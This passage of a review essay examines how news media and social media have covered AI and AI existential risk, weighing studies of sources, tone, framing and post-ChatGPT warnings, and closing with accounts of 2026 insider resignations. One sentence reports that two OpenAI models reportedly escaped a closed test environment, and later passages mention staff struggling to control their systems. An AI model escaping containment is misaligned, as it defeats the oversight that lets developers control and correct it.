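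The experts' tweets were 38% more negative than those of ordinary users, though still positive overall. The comparison is not quite fair. Manikonda and colleagues selected the ordinary users' tweets by hashtags such as #ai but collected the experts' whole timelines, so some of the experts' negative words may have had nothing to do with AI.

Manikonda and colleagues also concluded that the experts' tweets spread less widely, since users retweeted only 35% of them at least once, compared with 63% for ordinary users. But the average expert tweet received about 40 retweets, twice as many as the average tweet by an ordinary user, and the most retweeted one received 31,297. Most expert tweets were never retweeted and a few spread very widely, much as a few academics receive most of the news mentions.

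Hara, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the dynamics of interaction about generative artificial intelligence*, used a much broader definition. They studied posts on X from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 until June 2023, and counted as an expert anyone whose profile contained the word "scientist", "researcher" or "professor". They found 15,291 experts, who had written 50,487 posts about tools such as ChatGPT. The largest groups came from law and business. The definition suits research on a technology that affects many professions, but it includes a professor of contract law and leaves out someone who builds language models if their profile says only "engineer".

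Hara and colleagues read 99 expert posts and 901 replies and assigned each a role to see what experts and the public did in these discussions. Some people asked questions or merely reacted, while others corrected mistakes, added information or contributed knowledge of their own. Hara and colleagues concluded that members of the public had become "co-producers" of knowledge about AI. This conclusion best fits the livelier discussions, because the researchers chose only posts with at least three replies. The full collection had 36,315 replies to 50,487 posts, an average of less than one per post, so most experts on X had little conversation with the public.

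The two studies cannot show whether experts became more influential between 2017 and 2023, because hardly anyone would count as an expert under both definitions. The definition also affects how influential experts appear, since a single account like Musk's can shape the results for a group of 30 well-known names but would hardly matter among 15,000 professors and researchers.

### Company news and extinction news

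Industry can dominate AI news as a whole while a few famous people dominate coverage of existential risk, because that coverage is a small share of the total. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles on AI, including 600 about companies' products and 40 about human extinction. If famous people feature in 30 of those 40, they dominate coverage of extinction, but those 30 articles are only 3% of all AI news.

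Companies supply journalists with a steady stream of launches, investments and press releases. There is no comparable supply of news about existential risk, because the catastrophe has not happened and there is no product to show. Often the only news is that somebody has issued a warning. Editors are more likely to cover it if readers know the person's name, so a little-known researcher could make the same argument as Hawking in more detail and get no coverage.

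The British study found references to Musk in 12% of articles, a large share for one person. He was warning about AI while running a car company that was developing self-driving technology, so a reference to him could come from either role. A coder who sorts speakers by occupation will record him as an industry source even when a newspaper quotes him on human extinction.

The evidence that companies dominate ordinary coverage, which comes from counts of sources and articles, is much stronger than the evidence that celebrities dominate coverage of existential risk. The claim about celebrities relies mainly on Galanos's chronology, Neri and Cozman's work on Twitter and Nerlich's search of British newspapers. None of these is a count of every speaker in a representative set of articles on existential risk.

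Zai and colleagues classed only 277 of their 6,841 frames as apocalyptic, and journalists supplied 175 of these themselves. Half of the remaining 102 came from civil society. A journalist who writes that AI could wipe out humanity may be repeating an idea from Musk or Hawking in their own words, but the coders would attribute the frame to the journalist.

Opinion pages differ again because people can approach the newspaper themselves. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined 74 Swedish opinion articles on AI from the period after ChatGPT's release. Academics wrote 31 of them, more than any other group, and many of the articles on long-term risk. Computer science was their most common discipline, but none of the computer scientists wrote about long-term risk. They wrote about short-term risks or did not mention risk. Politicians and campaign groups did not write about long-term risk either.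 With so few articles, one computer scientist with different views could have changed the result. Still, the pattern resembles the one Galanos described for 2014 to 2018, when scholars from other fields wrote about AI's distant dangers.

Since 2023, industry voices have become harder to separate from people who warn about extinction. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis run companies that build advanced AI, and all three signed the statement on extinction risk. If an article quotes one of them on that danger, a study that sorts sources by employer will count the quote as further evidence that industry leads the debate.

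## Is coverage of AI hopeful or fearful?

Many people who build AI think the press is hostile to it. The Reuters Institute reports that computer scientists and technologists at companies privately complain about relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". The Guardian quoted Zachary Lipton, then an assistant professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, calling media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap". Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* offers a commercial explanation: people are more likely to read bad news.

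Some critics of the coverage also blame the press for public fear. In *Averting a.i. catastrophe*, a dissertation based partly on interviews with experts, Garvey (2019) wrote that AI scientists, developers and entrepreneurs had long dismissed public concerns as the irrational fears of people misled by unscrupulous media. ITIF (2017), an American technology policy think tank, objected to technology reporting in general. It assessed the tone of 250 articles published between 1986 and 2013 in three leading American newspapers, including the New York Times. It concluded that the tone was becoming more negative and warned that this would encourage unwise policies.

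A newspaper could run a story about killer robots every month and still be hopeful about AI in most of its articles, so the number of such stories and the overall tone of coverage have to be measured separately.

### How common are killer robots?

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) found 125,567 articles in American news sources from 2012 to 2020 that mentioned AI. Of these, 480, or about 0.4%, also contained terms such as "killer robots", "autonomous weapons", "threat to humanity" or "existential risk". The share peaked in 2015 and was 0.2% in 2020. Articles that described AI as a competition between countries or companies were more than three times as common.

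More than 95% of the articles used none of the four frames that Imbrie and colleagues looked for, partly because the collection includes press releases and a great deal of financial reporting. But in the New York Times, killer robots were the most common of the four frames. The newspaper published 121 of the 480 articles about killer robots, or about one a month over nine years, so an AI researcher who read the Times would have come across the subject fairly regularly.

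*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) used software to sort 3,098 articles into 14 groups by vocabulary. The articles appeared between January 2010 and May 2021 in the New York Times, the Guardian and two technology outlets, Wired and Gizmodo. Only 110 (3.6%) fell into the group on AI weapons. The largest group, with 691 articles (22%), had "robot", "science", "fiction" and "novel" among its most typical words. Science fiction was therefore common in these outlets, although many of the articles were about books and other works of art and did not use them to explain real technology.

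Critics also object to the pictures, especially stills from the *Terminator* films. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, examined 818 images that accompanied articles on AI in six German print outlets in 2019 and 2022–23. People were the main subject more often than robots. Kieslich and colleagues, who studied the text of German articles, made the same point with the phrase "hardly any science fiction" in their title.

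### Mostly positive on average

Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, set out to test the belief that negative coverage causes public concern about AI. They called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" and worried that it discouraged AI scientists from talking to journalists and the public. They used a Google program to score the sentiment of news articles from 1956 to 2018, mainly from the New York Times, and of a broader sample of news from three months in 2017 and 2018. Neither set of articles supported the claim that coverage was negative.

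Their result is good evidence against a general bias, but weaker evidence about the *Terminator* itself. A few alarming articles would barely change the average for six decades of coverage, but readers might still remember them. Google's program also doesn't show which words or sentences produced a score. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* criticises such "black-box methods" because other researchers cannot easily interpret the scores or examine them in detail.

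Korneeva and Salge (2022), in *Tracing the Legitimacy of Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion using simpler software. They started with 6,811 New York Times articles from 1980 to 2020 that contained "artificial intelligence" or a related term such as "machine learning". They removed articles with only one such mention, because they checked 100 of them and found that AI was not the main subject. In the remaining 2,543 articles, they counted words from standard lists of positive and negative words. The language was mostly positive and changed little over the forty years.

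The broadest evidence that coverage is hopeful comes from Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors, who reviewed 30 published studies. The Reuters Institute quotes their conclusion that most research had found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The two go together, since articles about products and investments tend to focus on what a technology can do. But many researchers have used the same few American and British newspapers, so the 30 studies are not independent of one another. Most of the studies also cover the years before ChatGPT.

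*Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI* found media portrayals of AI in medical screening and diagnosis to be far more positive than reporting on AI in general. Very few of the articles it studied discussed ethical, legal or social implications. Rana, Roemer and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study that found articles specifically about the ethics of AI to be neutral in tone. A newspaper's average tone therefore depends partly on how many of its AI articles are about health and how many are about debates over regulation.

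### More criticism since 2010

Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage in the four outlets they studied became more critical between 2010 and 2021. Articles they grouped under governance, which covers regulation and political debate, rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. "Bias" became one of the most frequent negative words in the collection.

They also searched for four "data risks": biased or discriminatory systems, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and false information. About 55% of the articles mentioned at least one. (The paper gives both 54.9% and a count of 1,761 articles, which would be 56.8%.) Bias appeared in 30% of all articles, surveillance in 24%, cybercrime or cyberwar in 20%, and false information in 9%. References to these risks increased over the decade.

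The growing criticism that Nguyen and Hekman measured was mostly about harms that existing systems could cause, such as a hiring program discriminating against women. None of the four risks is human extinction or loss of control. Bias came up in 69% of the articles on governance, compared with 11% of those on the development of the technology.

These counts measure how often articles mentioned a danger, not how worried the writers were. The software searched for words such as "privacy", "discrimination" and "racism", so an article about a program that protects privacy could count as mentioning surveillance, and a review of a novel about robots and racism could count as mentioning biased data. Nguyen and Hekman had two people check a random sample of 210 articles, and they agreed with the software in about 90% of cases. That makes large errors unlikely, but they were checking whether a risk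 was present, and a passing reference would be enough.

In the University of Vienna master's thesis *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) separately measured the emotional tone of an article's words and its "foresight", the balance between hopeful and threatening language about the future. Most studies combine the two. Paluch analysed 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets, excluding opinion pieces, and predicted in advance that both measures would become more positive.

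Only foresight rose, by 0.026 standard deviations a year, while tone fell by 0.031. (A standard deviation measures how much individual articles typically differ from the average.) Over seven years, the fall in tone adds up to about 0.22 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average article at the end of 2024 was gloomier than about 59% of articles at the beginning of 2018, and more hopeful about the future than about 57% of them. In both cases, 50% would mean no change. Few readers would have noticed either change, but both are statistically clear because the collection is so large.

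The two measures can move in opposite directions because journalists often describe present problems and future benefits in the same article. A report on a lawsuit over faulty diagnostic software will contain many negative words but may end with a forecast that such software will soon save thousands of lives. Tone fell by similar amounts in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, while the rise in foresight came mainly from centrist ones. Paluch included only articles with the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so the figures for the last two years may leave out many articles that mention only ChatGPT.

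Part of the fall in tone may also have little to do with AI. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that American headlines on all subjects became more negative between 2000 and 2019, with more anger, fear and sadness. If that trend continued, articles about AI would probably have become more negative even without a change in journalists' opinion of AI. Scoring articles on other subjects from the same 14 outlets would show how much of the change is specific to AI.

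### Anxious headlines

Pablo Sanguinetti and Bella Palomo thought that classifying coverage as positive or negative missed what was wrong with much of it. In *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), they tried instead to measure "AI anxiety", the uneasy feeling that headlines convey when they present AI as an alien being, independent of the people who build it. They used 1,682 headlines published in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The headlines came from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany.

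The anxiety index combines nine features of a headline, including whether AI is the subject of the sentence, whether it does something human, and whether the headline mentions a danger such as AI replacing people. Other features are typical of clickbait, such as questions, pronouns and references to an uncertain future. Headlines that name few people or places also score higher. An invented headline such as "Will ChatGPT write your wedding speech?" would have several features that the index counts as signs of anxiety, although hardly anyone would find it frightening.

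After the launch, the index rose by 10.6% overall, falling by 6.8% in the national newspapers and rising by 61.4% in the regional ones. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones before and after, but the balance became less favourable. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newspapers with little experience of AI wrote less balanced headlines when they suddenly had to cover it.

The regional figure probably exaggerates the change, because the mix of newspapers also changed. The article discusses individual changes for four of the five regional newspapers, and their scores rose by between 16% and 59%, all less than the 61% for the group. La Voz de Galicia, which had the lowest anxiety score of all ten newspapers, supplied 79 regional headlines before the launch. The published growth rates imply that its share of the regional total then fell from about three-quarters to about a third. This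 shift would have raised the group's average even if no newspaper had changed its style.

The nine features also do not reflect the same thing very consistently. McDonald's omega, a common measure of this consistency, was 0.587 for the index, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The index is more useful as a description of how headlines present AI than as a measure of fear.

### Why the studies disagree

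Several studies include the New York Times but measure it in different ways, so their results can be compared.

| Study | Years | How it measured tone | Result for the New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | 1986–2016 | Paid readers | Two to three optimistic articles for each pessimistic one |
| Garvey and Maskal | 1956–2018 | Google's sentiment program | No negative bias |
| Korneeva and Salge | 1980–2020 | Lists of positive and negative words | Mostly positive, with little change |
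| Nguyen and Hekman | 2010–2021 | Closeness in meaning to positive and negative words | Slightly below zero (−0.15) |

The negative score in the last row may mean only that the Times was less positive about AI than the other outlets in that study, especially Gizmodo. That would be compatible with the positive results in the rest of the table. The four outlets' averages range from −0.15 to 0.32, and their standard deviations are close to 1, which is typical of scores that software has adjusted so that the average of the whole collection is zero.

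The period a study covers also affects its results. In 2010 journalists wrote about AI mainly as a subject of research or fiction. Articles about biased software and facial recognition came later, so a study that runs from 2010 to 2021 includes that change. Paluch's study starts in 2018, when many of those articles had already appeared, so it measures only later changes. Garvey and Maskal's study ends in 2018, before the most recent criticism.

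Nguyen and Hekman suggested that the Times and the Guardian were more critical than the technology outlets partly because of their left-leaning politics. A study by Yi and colleagues supports this. They scored 7,840 articles from 2019 to 2021 and found that liberal outlets were more averse to AI than conservative ones, according to Nordot's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence*. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023) says they took each outlet's political leaning from AllSides, a company that rates media bias. Headlines on all subjects were more negative in right-leaning outlets, so liberal newspapers seem to have had particular objections to AI. A sample of mostly liberal newspapers will therefore make the press as a whole look more critical of AI than it is.

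German research shows how much the method alone can change the result. Rana and colleagues scored 2,240 articles from the tabloid Bild, the national Süddeutsche Zeitung and the regional Rheinische Post, and classed about 86% as positive. They also cite an analysis of 3,000 German publications in which 35% of articles were positive and 17% negative in 2021, and an industry association's finding that positive and negative coverage were roughly balanced from 2019 to 2022. For Bild, their software classed 12.7% of articles as negative, while an earlier study had found none.

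One reason is that Rana and colleagues classed only about 1.5% of articles as neutral. They counted an article as positive if it had even slightly more positive than negative words. Another researcher might treat all weak scores as neutral and find that far fewer of the same articles were positive.

Word lists can also misclassify an alarming sentence as hopeful. The positive list that Korneeva and Salge used includes "improve" and words beginning with "opportun-", so the invented sentence "Armies have an opportunity to improve machines that choose human targets" would have two positive matches.

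Human readers can recognise an alarming sentence, but they need rules for classifying mixed articles. In *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, coders classed an article as positive if it described benefits and left out possible harms or mentioned them only briefly. Under that rule, an article with ten hopeful paragraphs and a short warning is positive. Fast and Horvitz would also have called it optimistic, but they would have added the warning to their count of concerns. A study that reports only the overall classification will show less concern in the coverage than one that also counts concerns.

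Headlines can differ in tone from their articles, and studies of headlines disagree. Such Science, a website that summarises research, describes an analysis of 67,000 headlines from late 2020 to early 2024 in which 39.7% were negative. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a global study in which most headlines were neutral and negative ones outnumbered positive ones, the opposite of Sanguinetti and Palomo's result. Headlines are so short that a small difference in interpretation can change whether one is labelled positive or negative. Sanguinetti and Palomo give the example of an El País headline about AI that could detect breast cancer "in the poorest women". Software may label it negative because of the cancer and the poverty, or positive because of the better diagnosis, and people could disagree about it too.

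### How a fear can grow while the average stays positive

Even perfect measurements of tone could miss the growth of a particular fear. In an invented example, coders score every article on AI from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). Articles about autonomous weapons always score −1.5, and all other articles average 0.5.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about autonomous weapons | 2 | 50 |
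| Other articles on AI | 98 | 950 |
| All articles on AI | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average tone | 0.46 | 0.40 |

In the first year the total score is 98 × 0.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 46, which gives an average of 0.46 for 100 articles. In the second it is 950 × 0.5 − 50 × 1.5 = 400, or an average of 0.40 for 1,000 articles. A researcher who measures average tone will report that coverage was positive in both years and hardly changed, while one who counts articles about autonomous weapons will report a 25-fold increase. Those articles rose from 2% to 5% of AI coverage.

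The number of articles about killer robots grew even as their share of AI coverage fell. Imbrie and colleagues found 96 such articles in 2020, twice the average of 48 a year for 2012 to 2019, but total coverage of AI had grown so much that they made up only 0.2% of it. An AI researcher who complained in 2020 of seeing more stories about killer robots than before could easily have been right.

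## What happened to risk coverage after ChatGPT?

Articles on AI multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and warnings about AI multiplied faster. Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund collected articles from 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites for *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They found an average of 132 articles a month in the six months before the release and 842 a month in the six months after it. (Their abstract calls the increase tenfold, but these figures give 6.4.)

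Ryazanov and colleagues chose sites by traffic and left out those that require a subscription, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, so their collection shows what people read for free on sites such as the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. Some of these outlets had barely covered AI before. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles date from the first six months, and coverage on the five Indian sites grew roughly tenfold. The average number of mentions of AI per article also rose from 8.8 to 11.8, which suggests that AI was more often the main subject. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the real increase in coverage could be somewhat smaller.

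### Counting warnings

To measure danger, Ryazanov and colleagues kept the 49,120 sentences that mention AI and used a program to label the "semantic frames" in them. A semantic frame is a type of situation together with the roles people and things play in it, so it is much narrower than a frame in Entman's sense. In the headline "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" indicates the frame Warning, the artists have the role of speaker and the images are the topic.

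Ryazanov and colleagues then picked out 19 frames connected with danger. The total number of frames grew 7.6-fold between the two periods, so a danger frame's share of the total rose only if it grew faster than that. The growth figures below are calculated from their counts.

| Frame | Six months before | Six months after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 37 | 845 | 23 times |
| Risky situation | 116 | 1,644 | 14 times |
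| Being at risk | 110 | 1,156 | 11 times |
| Weapon | 55 | 425 | 8 times |
| Catastrophe | 65 | 442 | 7 times |
| All frames, dangerous or not | 48,972 | 371,183 | 7.6 times |

The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. This slightly overstates the rise, because the later articles mention AI more often, which gives the program more chances to find a danger. The share of danger frames among all frames, which avoids this problem, also rose, from 1.76% to 2.19%. The first three frames in the table account for all of that rise, while the combined share of the other 16 hardly changed. Journalists wrote more often that AI was risky or that somebody had warned about it, but mentions of weapons and catastrophes grew only about as fast as AI coverage overall.

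The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that can do a wide range of tasks as well as humans, also held steady. AGI appeared in about 1.9% of articles both before ChatGPT's release (15 articles) and after it (100 articles).

Two people also read 400 of the sentences with danger frames, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from practical dangers such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Vague threats, where a sentence mentions "AI risks" without naming any, also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5%.

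Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the clearest trends to ChatGPT. This is hard to doubt for the volume of coverage, which began to rise around the release. It is less certain for the Warning frame, because the second period also includes two famous warnings from the spring of 2023. Six-month averages cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of those warnings, but weekly counts of the frame would help.

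### A calmer picture from a larger collection

Xian and colleagues studied nearly 25,000 English-language articles about language models and classed 66% of them as neutral and 28% as positive, which leaves about 6% negative. The most common topic was companies' development of the technology (19% of the articles), followed by regulation and security (16%). Regulation and security was the least positive of the four main topics, and its weekly average sentiment was often between neutral and negative.

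Topics differed widely between countries. Regulation and security made up 35% of the Canadian articles and 31% of the British ones, while 38% of the Indian articles were about companies' technology. Regulation and security includes phishing, data protection and European law, so articles on the topic may not mention human extinction.

Articles that frame AI as a danger can become more common while sentiment analysis still rates most coverage neutral, because it may well rate a factually worded report of a warning as neutral. The many press releases in Xian and colleagues' collection also made its tone more favourable. Xian and colleagues measured sentiment with a program tuned on tweets, which labelled only about 74% of tweets correctly in tests and may do worse on long articles.

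In *Less hype, more drama* (University of Manchester), João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined how the New York Times, de Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil wrote about AI from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that all three newspapers treated AI's arrival as unavoidable but its outcome as open, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. Magalhães and Smit call this "open-ended technological inevitability". The coverage was neither simply enthusiastic nor simply fearful, and all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

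Magalhães thinks coverage that presents AI as inevitable helped the large technology companies, because readers who believe AI is coming anyway have little reason to ask whether it should. He wanted journalists to give more space to people who call for radical resistance. His criticism applies to alarming articles as much as to hopeful ones, since an article can present AI as both terrifying and unstoppable.

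### The warnings of 2023

The first of the year's three big warnings was the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March. It asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton wanted to speak freely about the risks, and said he no longer believed that general AI was decades away.

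The third warning, on 30 May, was a single 22-word sentence calling for the world to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, told the New York Times that it was short because the signatories did not all agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. He had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The brevity made the statement easier to sign, but left journalists with little to report except the word "extinction" and the signatories' names.

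Observers disagreed about how much attention the statement got. CNN (2023) complained that news organisations had treated it as "just another headline", with none of the urgency its signatories felt. *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, was sceptical about extinction but noted "widespread media coverage". Both may be right, because hundreds of outlets can each run one short article and then drop the subject.

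Nobody seems to have measured how any of the three warnings affected the volume of coverage. Xian and colleagues found a surge in articles on regulation and security in the week of 7 May, which they suggest followed a meeting on 4 May between the White House and the heads of large technology companies. But the news about Hinton had appeared only three days before that meeting, so it is impossible to tell from weekly counts which mattered more. Ryazanov and colleagues' collection ends on 31 May, a day after the extinction statement, so it misses nearly all the coverage of that statement.

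Their data do show a change in whom journalists wrote about. Frames for leadership, such as "CEO" or "minister", rose from 0.6% to 1.1% of all frames, and frames for statements rose from 2.5% to 3.5%. After ChatGPT, articles about AI included more quotations and mentioned powerful people more often, even before most of the reaction to the extinction statement.

### Was there an "AI panic"?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, uses "AI panic" to describe journalism that gives prominence to claims about future extinction. According to the Reuters Institute's summary of her criticism, such stories follow the newsroom rule "if it bleeds, it leads" and divert attention from present problems, including discrimination and AI's energy use. The number of such stories in newspapers does not show whether the stories reduce concern about those problems.

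Freethink cites striking examples of risk coverage, such as Time magazine's June 2023 cover, which read "The End of Humanity", and a headline elsewhere about evil robots that would rise up "like the Terminator". It argues that two communities shape the discussion of AI risk and that journalists should tell their readers so. One is the rationality community, which formed around websites about clear thinking and has long debated dangerous AI. The other is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into research on AI risk.

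In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) provide the most useful counts for judging how common such stories were. They collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI, published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that report harmful effects, summarise each effect and sort the summaries into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

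| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles that report harm |
|---|---|
| Society, including jobs, politics and deception | 50.6% |
| Law and rights, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Effects on thinking and feeling | 14.2% |
| Dangerous or abusive content | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environment | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in about 1,180 of the articles on AI, or 2.8%. The category includes loss of control and AI that works against human interests, so the share that discussed extinction itself was probably lower. In some categories, more than a third of GPT-4o's labels differed from those of the human coders. The collection also leaves out articles behind paywalls, so it provides little evidence about newspapers such as the New York Times.

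An average over nearly three years could also hide a short panic. Suppose the same number of articles on AI harms appeared in each of the 34 months. If existential risk featured in 30% of them for two months and in 5.8% for the other 32, the average would still be 7.2%. Allaham and colleagues do not give monthly figures, so Weiss-Blatt could be right about the summer of 2023 even though stories featuring existential risk were a small minority over the whole period.

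Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compared 7,893 articles from American outlets over the same period. When writing about the safety of AI systems, left-leaning outlets concentrated on unreliable products, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on systems that might escape human control or destroy humanity. Earlier research had found liberal outlets more hostile to AI overall, so the outlets that criticise AI most are not necessarily the ones that write most about extinction.

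Another reply to Weiss-Blatt is that the threat was a proper subject for news because experts were seriously debating it, whether or not they agreed. The Columbia Journalism Review made this argument in its *Q&A* (2023) with the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It is a good reason to report the debate, though it does not excuse headlines about evil robots. Journalists can report the debate and also explain, as Freethink asked, who is taking part and where their ideas come from.

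### Slow down or speed up?

People who work with AI also had difficulties with these arguments. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Jacy Reese Anthis, Erik Brynjolfsson and James Evans analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts up to April 2023. They also did 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

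Their software represents each word as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where words that people use in similar ways lie close together. It then looks for a small set of directions from which it can approximately rebuild the position of every word. Each direction is a topic, which the researchers name by looking at its nearest words. On Twitter, the words nearest to the topic they named "Existential Risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". The closest equivalent they list for newspapers is "X-risk Campaigns", whose nearest words include "doomsday", "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop". This suggests that Twitter users discussed the outcome itself, while newspapers more often covered the subject through organised campaigns, though the researchers list only a selection of their topics.

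Anthis and colleagues identified three main debates about AI in the texts and interviews: how to build it, whether it is a tool or something more like a colleague, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. Most interviewees who discussed the third emphasised either the benefits or the dangers. One said in 2023 that words like "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely". Strong language may therefore put off some of the professionals it is meant to persuade, even if it makes headlines.

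A warning can also backfire. Anthis and colleagues imagine someone saying that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry. If listeners remember only the first half, the message may excite investors and speed up AI development. They point out that Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the longest-standing advocates of slowing AI down, with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. They did not measure how often this happens. They also found their interviewees through LinkedIn events, so the sample was probably more engaged with AI than most people in the field.

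### One story in ten

By 2025 AI had become an everyday subject in the news. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets through Media Cloud, an open-source platform for analysing news. From January 2025 to June 2026, the share of stories mentioning AI stayed near 10%, while about 2% mentioned climate change.

Only about 0.05% of stories mention both AI and climate change. If the two subjects were unrelated, one would expect 2% of AI stories to mention climate change. That would be 0.2% of all stories, four times as many as Simon found. Although AI data centres use a great deal of electricity, journalists rarely connected AI with the climate, at least in those words.

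The 10% includes stories that mention AI only once, and it doesn't measure how worried their tone was. Nobody seems to have published a count of existential-risk stories for 2025 or 2026. If they still made up 2.8% of AI stories, the share that Allaham and colleagues' data imply for 2022 to 2024, they would be about 0.28% of all news stories, or roughly one in 360. This is a guess, since it combines figures from different outlets and years.

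People who followed AI risk thought the subject had faded. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* looked back at 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, and observed that people had since started using AI to plan children's birthday parties. Companies' own talk of safety did not attract much coverage either. Carma, a media analysis company, examined 12,000 articles from 2025 for its report *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27%, and Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic presents itself as more cautious than its rivals, 4%.

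### Warnings from inside the companies

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned and warned that "the world is in peril". Several other insiders spoke out around the same time. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that people in technology and business were obsessed with the subject, but that it hardly registered in the White House or Congress. In July, shortly after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

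Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September reached far more people than any of these. Lichtenberg compared it with earlier resignations that also came with public warnings.

| Person | Company | Date | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

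Sharma and Coxon left the same company seven months apart with similar messages, yet Coxon's post had about a hundred times as many views. The view counts cover different periods and don't measure how many individual people saw each post, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. Inside knowledge alone therefore cannot explain why a warning spreads. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, publicly agreed with Coxon, an advantage Sharma lacked. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said publicly that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026).

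Lichtenberg offers two further explanations. Americans had turned against data centres in February and March, so Coxon was addressing people who already distrusted the industry. His post may also have set off what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma. A small accident, such as which account reposted him first, could explain much of the difference in view counts.

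According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people also took Hubinger's statement for a blunder or for deliberate marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Nobody could have suspected Hawking of such marketing in 2014. The suspicion is more plausible for a current employee than for one who has just resigned, and it hardly applies to the many outsiders who had said the same thing for years.

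On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that many staff at the two companies doubted whether their most powerful models could ever be sold safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) lists the options the staff were debating: using such models only inside the company, offering narrower products to a few customers, or no longer training more powerful models.

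In 2014 a physicist and an entrepreneur warned about machines that did not yet exist, and in 2023 some of the scientists who had made modern AI possible warned about where it was heading. Mills's sources described systems that their own colleagues had built and were struggling to control. Readers could look up the physicist, Stephen Hawking, and find out what he knew about AI, but they have to trust a reporter's judgement of anonymous sources.

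The headlines changed too. Editors put Hawking's name in them in 2014, while the Axios headline names two companies and no person. The same day, TMZ, which normally covers celebrities' private lives, published *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026).

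## Did warnings or real events drive attention to AI risk?

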